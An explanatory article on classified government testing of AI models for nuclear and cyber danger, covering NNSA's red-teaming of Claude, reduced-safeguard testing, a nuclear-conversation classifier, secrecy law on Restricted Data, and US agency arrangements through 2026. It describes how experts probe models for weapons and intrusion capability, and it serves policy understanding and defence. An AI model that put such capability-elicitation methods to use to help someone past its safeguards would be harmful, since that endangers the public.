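# Classified national-security testing of AI models by developers and state agencies

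## What classified testing of AI models is

Classified testing of an AI model is testing that depends on information a government keeps secret. People with security clearances give the model questions and tasks, often on computers approved for secret material. They judge the results against facts they are not allowed to share with the public or, often, with the company that built the model. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and their laboratories, began such tests in April 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a top secret environment before.

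Cyberattack has since become the other large subject of secret testing. The US government changed who tests what several times during 2026, so a description of the arrangements is of little use without a date.

### Why some tests need secret knowledge

Much testing for dangerous capabilities requires no secret information. To test whether a model can break into a network, a programmer can build a practice network and see whether the model gets in. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did something close to this with Claude. Anthropic reports that they emulated attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. Similarly, a chemist outside government can often check a model's proposed synthesis against a large open literature, or try the harmless steps in a laboratory.

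Neither check is possible for nuclear weapons. Nobody outside a few state programmes can test a design, and the facts needed to check one on paper are secret. In the United States, these facts are Restricted Data, a legal category for nuclear-weapons information that is secret from the moment it exists. If a model describes part of a weapon, a physicist without a clearance can catch mistakes in textbook physics but can't tell whether the rest would work, and has nowhere to look it up. A weapons scientist can judge the rest. Anthropic gives much the same reason for going to NNSA, saying that the sensitivity of the information makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

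A tester's marks on a model's answers are as sensitive as the answers themselves. A tester who writes "wrong at the fourth step" reveals something about that step, and a full set of marked answers would be a fair guide to the subject. The test record therefore has to stay secret even when the model's answers contain nothing useful.

Cyber testing has a different reason for secrecy. A tester needs secret information to grade an answer to a nuclear question, but outsiders can usually see whether a cyber intrusion succeeded. In a cyber test, the choice of tasks can be the secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is mostly critical of the secret cyber benchmark that the US government set out to build in 2026, but grants that classifying it keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

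### Terms

Governments classify information by the harm that disclosing it would do. The American levels are confidential, secret and top secret; the British levels are official, secret and top secret. A clearance is official permission for a person or a company site to handle classified information up to a stated level. The holder must also have a need to know, meaning a task that requires that particular information. A top secret clearance does not entitle an analyst who works on computer intrusions to read about warheads.

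A classified environment consists of computers, networks and rooms that a government has approved for information at a stated classification level. NNSA (2026) announced one such environment on 30 June 2026, a cloud service set up with Amazon Web Services for "Secret/Restricted Data".

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Ordinary customers don't have this file and instead send their questions over the internet to a computer that the developer controls. A tester can't send secret questions this way, so either the model must be installed in the classified environment or the tester must ask only questions that are safe to send out.

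Red teaming is testing in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour or information out of a system. They often work on a reduced-safeguard model, a version from which the developer has removed some or all of the refusals and filters. They do this because a tester can't learn from a refusal what the model could do for someone who got round it.

Testers try to estimate uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other resources that person has. A model that accurately recites a public physics textbook gives hardly any uplift to someone who owns the textbook. A nuclear tester therefore has to know whether each answer is right and whether it was already public.

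Developers report a model's tests and safeguards in a system card, a document published with the model. Many readers outside government learn of classified tests mainly from these cards.

### Testing for danger, testing for use, and use

News about AI on classified networks runs together three activities that have little in common beyond the computers.

Testing a model for danger means finding out what a hostile or reckless person could do with it. NNSA's work on Claude is an example, and nearly everything that follows is about such tests.

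Testing a model for government use means finding out whether officials can rely on it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires the security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Excellent skill at finding software flaws is a concern when testing a model for danger, but an advantage when choosing a tool for a cyber-defence team. Danger testers also want the safeguards off, while buyers want to test the version that staff will use.

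A model's presence on a classified computer is not evidence that anyone has tested it for danger, because agencies also use models for secret work that involves no test of them. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had moved to a classified network, was running reasoning models from the developer OpenAI. Scientists there were to use the machine to study problems such as the ageing of plutonium. NNSA's June 2026 cloud likewise supports design, simulation and data analysis.

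One episode from June 2026 shows how easily the categories blur. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly secure government systems, and that it had identified some within hours. Finley (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, calls this a testing exercise, but the agencies were testing their own computers. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's claim was narrower, since finding a vulnerability within hours does not mean exploiting it within hours. The exercise is still relevant to the model's danger, because a model that finds flaws for a system's owner could also find them for an attacker. However,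 it was not a controlled measurement of the model, and nobody has published enough about it to treat it as one.

Purchasing bans are also separate from classified testing. Shortly before Anthropic released a preview of Mythos in April 2026, the defence department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The label is a decision about a supplier and doesn't show how a model performed in a test.

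### From agreement to scrutiny

The steps in classified testing are, in order, agreement, installation, testing, findings, safeguards, publication and scrutiny. NNSA's work on Claude is the best-documented American example, and it shows the limits of what is publicly known.

Developers take part voluntarily, so testing begins with an agreement on which models the government sees, which safeguards are removed, and who may learn what. If the test questions are secret, the model is then installed in a secure environment. For the NNSA pilot, Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA staff then red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for about a year, moving from Claude 3 Sonnet to its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, during the pilot.

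Anthropic did not disclose the results of the pilot because the work was sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether the models did well or badly on weapons questions.

The safeguard is much better documented. NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. They used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Knowledge from a secret test can thus shape a public product even though the test record remains secret.

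The work was published on 21 August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported 96% accuracy in testing the same day. That figure is the filter's accuracy on artificial conversations that Anthropic generated for the test. It does not measure how much Claude knew about weapons.

The public has learned less about cyber testing. The White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August 2026, but it had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who took part. What the public did learn came from a developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive".

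The last step is scrutiny, in which an outside body such as a legislature, an auditor or perhaps an allied government checks the work of the developer and the testing agency. This is the least developed step. Hickok points out that the president's order on the cyber benchmark doesn't require an unclassified summary to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

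If a test finds no danger, no new safeguard is needed, and an agency may keep even the existence of a test secret. There is plenty of public evidence about agreements and a fair amount about safeguards, but very little about the tests and findings that come between them. The value of both the agreements and the safeguards depends on those tests and findings.

### Who does the testing

NNSA keeps the American nuclear stockpile safe and reliable and works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. These two jobs rarely go together, and because NNSA does both, its staff can judge whether a model's answer is correct and also consider who might want it. In October 2024 President Biden gave NNSA the lead in testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and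 NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

CAISI, the AI testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the developers' main point of contact. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations by then, but not how many were classified, and notes that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards. CAISI also convenes TRAINS, a taskforce of US agencies with expertise in the various dangers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records the taskforce's founding.

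The centre has changed its name twice. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The new name matches the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which Terrill reported in November in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The centre's budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report that América TeVé ran in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. When that report ran, the centre had no permanent head, and members of Congress had begun to ask in August why it had stopped publishing its safety reports.

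Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, determines which AI models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. In late August 2026, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme.

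In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) usually tests major models before their release. Other British agencies, such as the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, hold secret knowledge of their own. British access to models depends on American companies and, lately, on the US government. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. Later in September 2026, the White House asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to press reports collected in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

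### Timeline, April 2024 to October 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | NNSA begins red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet | Axios |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Axios |
| October 2024 | President Biden gives NNSA the lead on nuclear and radiological testing | Department of Energy |
| 20 November 2024 | The AI Safety Institute announces the TRAINS taskforce | NIST |
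| June 2025 | The Commerce Secretary turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI | NIST |
| 21 August 2025 | Anthropic announces the nuclear conversation classifier | Axios |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| By early August 2026 | The White House finalises its testing framework without publishing it | CBS News |
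| September 2026 | The White House reportedly asks two developers to hold new models back from UK AISI | ITPro |
| 12 October 2026 | The Information reports a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House | Reuters |

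## What secrecy law allows testers and developers to share

Two separate systems of American law apply to secret tests of AI models. Cyber testing by NSA falls under Executive Order 13526, a presidential order that covers most government secrets. NNSA's assessments of what a model knows about weapons fall mainly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, while the Act's definition of Restricted Data covers facts about nuclear weapons wherever they come from. A developer can therefore be fairly sure what it may share after a cyber test, but much less sure after a nuclear one.

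### National security information under Executive Order 13526

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

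Authority to classify information belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials who hold a written delegation. Many more people apply their decisions. For example, a tester who summarises classified information in a new report carries over its marking and needs no classification authority to do so.

The condition about government ownership leaves developers much freedom. If a company's engineers find that their model can break into a practice network, the finding belongs to the company, and the order gives nobody the power to classify it. NSA's score for the same model on a secret benchmark is government information, so NSA can keep it secret. Results from work under a government contract are less clear-cut, since they may count as produced for the government. A contractor who believes some of their results should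 be classified must protect them and send them to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify them.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. An agency therefore can't lawfully classify a test report to hide that the test was botched. The ban has limited force because it depends on the official's purpose, and a report on a botched test will probably contain real secrets that give a lawful reason to withhold it. Only people already authorised to hold the information can use the order's formal procedure to challenge its classification, and the order creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court. Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently misclassify information face sanctions, up to removal from their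 posts.

### Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002), Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946, when it carried the Manhattan Project's wartime controls into civilian law. The 1954 Act defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy (Department of Energy, *Restricted Data*). Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

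The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, read literally, would cover a school lesson on power stations, so what people can share depends largely on what the government has released. Under the Department of Energy's regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that subjects such as basic physics, most civilian reactor technology and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret. A model can therefore explain fission without revealing secrets, but its description of a working weapon component may be classified.

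The department's Director of Classification decides whether to classify new facts. The director considers, among other things, whether a fact is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification system, and whether it would help a terrorist or a foreign state. The director must also weigh the benefits of publication, and can't classify the fact if significant doubt remains. Until the director decides, the regulations presume that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is Restricted Data.

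| | National security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act and Energy Department regulations |
| Who decides about new information | The president, designated officials and their delegates | The Energy Department's Director of Classification |
| Information produced without the government | Outside the order | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it in writing |
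| End of secrecy | A set date, usually within 25 years | Only when an authorised official declassifies it |
| Last appeal for someone challenging a classification | A panel drawn from several agencies | An Energy Department official |

The regulations repeat the order's ban on using classification to hide error or embarrassment, and also forbid classifying information that bears solely on public or worker health and safety. The last row of the table matters more in practice, because a cleared scientist who thought NNSA had classified a failed test as Restricted Data to hide it would end up appealing to NNSA's own parent department.

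In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which these regulations would expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the Secretary of Energy extends them. The department was to withdraw the rule if it received significant objections by 29 June. The Act would stay in force either way. The procedures described here come from the regulations as of 9 July 2026.

### How a company and its staff qualify

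Under Obama's order, a person needs three things before receiving classified information: a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The executive branch decides who has a need to know, so a company can't grant it to its own staff. An agency must also establish that a person needs access before it starts the clearance process, so a developer can't get staff cleared in advance in case a test comes up.

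The company's site needs its own clearance to hold secret material. The company can't apply for one itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The government then clears the company's key managers and examines who owns and controls it. Employees go through individual background investigations. They generally need the Energy Department's "Q" clearance for access to nuclear-weapons data at the secret level, and the department's regulations require anyone getting access to Restricted Data to be trained first on what information might fall into that category.

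The Act also lets the Energy Department share Restricted Data with Defense Department employees and contractors whose duties require it, under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the sections that follow it. The Defense Department must certify the need and have adequate security procedures. NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so its staff could receive weapons data this way. Private companies can apply for access permits, but according to the Code of Federal Regulations these exclude top secret material and anything on the design, manufacture or use of weapons. A permit would therefore not help a developer find out how a model had done on weapons questions.

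A developer's employee with a security clearance can be told the result of a classified test but can't repeat it to the uncleared colleagues who train the model.

### An answer that the tester knows to be right

Suppose an engineer without a clearance has built a model, and a weapons scientist at a national laboratory is testing it. The model answers a question about a weapon, and the scientist knows that the answer is both correct and secret.

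She may write down the answer and her verdict in full, but only on a system approved for that level of secrecy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations she marks her note as a working paper, with a date and the highest classification it might turn out to need. An official trained in classification has to review it before it leaves her team, or once she has kept it for more than 180 days. If no existing guide covers the fact, the note stays at "Secret Restricted Data" or above until the department decides, which can take 90 days. The model's own answers are output from a classified computer, and they need review too unless someone has already marked them properly. (On this point the regulations refer the reader to their list of definitions instead of the review procedure, apparently by mistake.)

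A tester with access to Restricted Data can't tell an uncleared engineer that a model's answer is right. People with such access must not confirm the accuracy or classification status of suspected secrets they find in the open literature. An answer in a private test may not count as open literature, but the criminal law would still apply. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, current and former federal workers and contractors can be fined up to $12,500 for knowingly sharing such data with someone who isn't authorised to receive it. The Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who passes the data on with reason to believe that the recipient will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to life for anyone who intends that result.

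A scientist testing a model can disclose a secret to its developer by telling him which of the model's answers are correct. Suppose the model gives eight different answers when asked the same question many times. The developer has no way to choose between them, short of running a weapons programme. The scientist would reveal the secret by confirming the correct answer or by ruling out the other seven.

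She therefore can't safely correct the wrong answers either. If she points out mistakes and declines to comment on everything else, the engineer will soon learn that her silence means an answer is right. To be safe, she has to decline to comment on every answer, right or wrong. She also has to be careful with requests, because telling the engineer to delete the log of one conversation, or to block one narrow topic, shows that it is important.

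This is a problem for testing, since the engineer wanted to learn from the test whether his model gives correct answers. He can get a clearance and show a need to know, or the department can write guidance that is safe to share with him, as NNSA did with its list of warning signs for Claude.

Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data, whether the developer or the laboratory, must first submit it to the Energy Department for another review. An official who may remove secret passages from a report for use inside government has no authority to do so for public release. The department prefers authors to put the secrets in a separate addendum, which can leave the main report publishable. The department's classification guides would determine whether a developer could publish even a sentence such as "the model did well." Outsiders can't check the guides, because the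 department limits even the unclassified ones to people with a need to know.

### Public facts that become secret together

Officials can classify a collection of facts even when none of them is secret on its own. Under Obama's order, the collection must reveal an association or relationship that the individual facts don't reveal and that meets the ordinary standards for secrecy.

The nuclear regulations distinguish two ways that unclassified information can become classified when it is combined. In association, two or more unclassified facts combine into a classified statement. For example, a project's name and a location might both be public, but a statement that the project happens there might be classified. In compilation, a large number of similar items becomes classified because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds value. If no guide covers a compilation of possible Restricted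 Data, only the Director of Classification can classify it.

A set of test questions can be classified as a compilation. An examiner could write 500 harmless questions from published sources, and the full set might still show which problems weapons scientists consider hard, or which gaps in public knowledge they most want to keep open. The Code of Federal Regulations also bars officials from marking individual passages of such a document as secret, since no single passage is. The agency then can't release a version with the secret parts blacked out, so it must withhold the whole set.

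When a language model answers a broad question, it can draw on many documents and present the relevant parts in order, which is the selection and arrangement that the regulations describe. Its answer could therefore be classified even if the developer removed every classified document from the training data.

### Whether a model's output can be Restricted Data

The engineer in the example still has a correct answer stored on an ordinary company server, and courts have not settled whether that answer is Restricted Data.

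The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers all data on nuclear weapon design, no matter who produced it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that someone who works out a weapon design without any secret source still holds Restricted Data, and that the same reasoning applies to a model. Their historical example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. They say the government classified his work.

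Their main precedent is *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979, after interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees, Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the science was in the public domain but objected to "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", which is close to the modern idea of compilation. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before a full trial.

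The precedent is weaker than it sounds because no appeals court ever ruled on the injunction. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material later that year, and the magazine then published the article. The government had also run into the confirmation problem, because suing revealed that Morland was close to the truth.

The department's own regulations are a good argument against the view that private information becomes secret automatically. When private people produce information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and with a public notice, which need not reveal any details. This step would seem unnecessary if the information were already secret. Officials have rarely used this power. Secrecy News first reported a single case, SILEX, a laser process for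 enriching uranium, then issued a correction after the department's classification director recalled at least one other, also involving laser enrichment.

Free speech law is another obstacle to classification. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect text that people use language models to produce, though probably not model weights. They regard classifying AI research as a prior restraint, a government block on speech before publication. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A complete and workable weapon design might meet that test, but a partly correct answer from a chatbot probably wouldn't.

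How the law treats a model's output may depend largely on whether the fact is new. If a model reproduces something the government already holds as Restricted Data, the output seems to contain Restricted Data on any ordinary reading, because the regulations define information as facts and knowledge in any medium. The Secretary's power applies more naturally when a model produces an idea that no government scientist has had. But the regulations don't address a private model that independently arrives at an existing secret, and a court could rule either way.

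Even if an output is Restricted Data, the developer hasn't necessarily committed a crime, because the heavier offences require intent or a reason to believe that someone will use the data to do harm. Zhang and Henderson think this requirement protects developers less than it appears to. In United States v. Progressive, Judge Warren more or less inferred the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the information, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models may become dangerous in this way. On this reading, a company that tests its models and publishes warnings would, perversely, be in a worse legal position than one that did neither.

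Secrecy law could affect developers most when their models' weights are public. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights might be Restricted Data if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them and nobody can reliably prevent it. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the outputs, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If weights did count, a developer could lawfully keep them only in a classified environment, and a developer who had already released them could not get them back. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for developers, because private conversations with officials work only for a few large companies. They also doubt that restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest focusing more on later steps toward a weapon.

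### The British position

Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, whether a disclosure is an offence depends mainly on who makes it and what damage it causes. The Act has no equivalent of the American rule that nuclear-weapons facts are secret from the start. Crown servants and government contractors commit an offence if, without lawful authority, they make a damaging disclosure of defence information they hold through their work. Members of the security and intelligence services can commit one even if their disclosure does no damage, and someone who receives a leaked secret and passes it on can also be guilty. (The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying.) If a British engineer's model produced a weapons fact unaided, the 1989 Act would probably not apply to him, because he would have received nothing from an official, but a cleared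 tester who confirmed the answer could well be committing an offence. British testers may also have to protect American secrets, because Britain receives U.S. nuclear-weapons data under a 1958 agreement. The U.S. Code allows the president to authorise such exchanges with a country that has already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons.

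## The US taskforce and the agreements that open classified testing

Secrecy law limits what testers can tell a developer, but it doesn't give them access to the developer's models. Developers grant that access voluntarily, and the agencies with the relevant secrets are scattered across the government. The US therefore uses CAISI, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, as an intermediary between the developers and those agencies.

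### The memorandum of October 2024

President Biden set out this division of labour on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. He made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government's main contact for developers and gave it the unclassified tests. The institute was to check before release whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, or act harmfully without human direction. The memorandum gave it no responsibility for nuclear risk.

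The classified tests were assigned to the agencies that held the relevant secrets. The NSA, acting through its AI Security Center, had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

NNSA received the most detailed instructions. It was to build facilities that could run tests with Restricted Data and secret information about threats. NNSA also needed automated tests, an interface through which human experts could red-team a model, and the technical and legal means to bring in a company's model quickly and securely. It had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days, by 22 April 2025. It was to test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, again after further training that might improve its performance.

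The evaluation also had to be complete within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right classification level. Time spent beforehand negotiating with the company and installing the model on a classified computer would not have counted toward the limit, even if it took months.

For chemical and biological weapons, the government was still only planning classified tests. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for them. The roadmap had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking an evaluation for weapons development, a real concern because treaties ban developing both kinds of weapon. The Energy Department was also to set up a pilot project with facilities for such tests.

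Biden wanted the institute to collect the results, so every agency that tested an AI system had to send them there within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. The Energy Department also had to give the president a yearly assessment that summarized each nuclear evaluation and advised whether anything needed fixing.

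The exception for classified information weakened this plan, because the institute might have had to relay a warning without seeing the evidence for it.

### What replaced it in June 2026

None of these assignments is still in force. President Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

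The new memorandum took the old one's place without taking over most of its testing tasks.

| Task under NSM-25, October 2024 | Nearest provision in the published text of NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute: contact with developers, unclassified tests | None; the text does not mention the Commerce Department |
| NSA: classified tests of cyber danger | NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI |
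| NNSA: classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological danger | None; the Energy Department is to help form security partnerships with companies |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute: roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | None |
| All testing agencies: results to the institute within 30 days | Agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable" |

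NSPM-11 is mainly about getting the government to use AI, and most of its testing provisions concern whether officials can rely on the systems they adopt. It also calls for joint red-teaming with willing companies, but the stated purpose of those partnerships is to protect American AI from attackers, including rivals who try to copy a model by training another on its answers. This red-teaming could reveal dangerous knowledge in a model, but participants aren't required to look for it.

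Three days before NSPM-11, Trump gave the NSA's director a new role on the cyber side in Executive Order 14409. The published text of NSPM-11 creates no similar role for nuclear testing, but its classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, might create one.

Agencies can still test AI models even though the order to do so has ended. NSPM-11 does not change the authority agencies have by law, and NNSA had begun red-teaming Claude six months before Biden signed NSM-25. But NNSA no longer has deadlines to meet or a duty to share results with CAISI, and its department no longer has to report to the president each year. These were the parts of the 2024 arrangement that would have made it hard for testing to lapse unnoticed inside the government.

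CAISI lost less than the table suggests. By May 2026, NIST was attributing the centre's role as the developers' main contact to a decision by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which did not depend on Biden's memorandum.

### The TRAINS taskforce

TRAINS stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The AI Safety Institute announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after NSM-25, and NIST presented it as a way of carrying out the memorandum. The institute took the chair. The other founding members were:

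- the Defense Department, including NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

Their subjects were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The classified tests in NSM-25 covered a narrower range, which did not include conventional weapons.

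NIST's announcement did not name the ten laboratories. The Energy Department has 17, including NNSA's three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). A taskforce on nuclear risk would probably include those three, but the announcement doesn't confirm it.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), whose researchers used Claude to emulate attacks on a water plant, is a confirmed member of the taskforce. In December 2024 it named its two representatives, Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja expected to help evaluate models before release and find out whether people could use them for harmful activities. Hodas hoped the work would show which safeguards new models need. This work calls for AI expertise as much as weapons expertise, so the laboratories probably contribute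 skill in evaluation as well as secret knowledge.

Initially, members were to lend expertise, equipment and other resources, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. In May 2026, NIST described a smaller role, saying that evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's evaluations and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The taskforce therefore seems more like a standing meeting of specialists than a laboratory with its own staff and computers.

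By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, but how much it had grown depends on how the founding members are counted. The founding announcement's summary lists six bodies, including both the Defense Department and NSA, which is part of the department. Counting CISA and the Defense Department's AI office separately brings the founding total to eight. NIST didn't identify the agencies that joined later.

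The taskforce's charter, budget and list of tests it has worked on are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a member agency can insist on testing a model that CAISI has obtained, or whether TRAINS has ever organised a classified test. The taskforce's status after June 2026 is also unclear. NIST updated its description of TRAINS on 4 May, a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum that the taskforce was meant to carry out. The government has published no other formal basis for TRAINS, which may now depend on its members' voluntary participation.

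### New names for the same offices

The center that chairs the taskforce has had three names in two years. Its second name, CAISI, stood for Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The name became CAISSI after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

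The exact date of that change is uncertain, but NIST was using the new name on 24 November, when it asked in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift.

Two other founding members of TRAINS have changed names. NSA's AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center by mid-October. On 13 November the Defense Department's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and the department promised that existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Searches under the offices' 2024 names will miss their recent work.

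Leadership changes have probably mattered more. In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of the centre.

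### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to evaluate the companies' models before and after release and to do related research. NIST summarised the agreements in a press release that later disappeared from its website. The summary is much less specific than a contract would be.

The release's only clause on classified work says that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". That could mean that a company has promised to install its model on a classified network when asked, or only that the agreement doesn't prevent it from doing so. The release doesn't specify the classification level, a deadline, which agency would run the computers, or whether a company could agree to unclassified testing but refuse classified testing.

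NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, but it did not say that the three companies have to. If they don't have to, NSA or NNSA might install a model for a classified test only to find that it declines the questions they most want to ask.

The provision for evaluators from other agencies is probably the most useful of the three. Once a developer has signed with CAISI and supplied a model, a specialist from NSA or a national laboratory can join the evaluation without their agency negotiating its own contract. The specialist can then give feedback through TRAINS. The agreement doesn't relax the rules on sharing secret results with the company, however.

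OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. NIST's release doesn't name either company, but describes the new agreements as building on "previously announced partnerships", which CAISI had renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. These are almost certainly the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. It's less certain that the renegotiated versions have the same clause on classified environments, because the release's sentence about that clause uses the phrase "the agreements", which could mean the three new ones or all five.

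Anthropic, at least, did not need such a clause. NNSA had access to its model in April 2024, four months before the company had any agreement with the institute.

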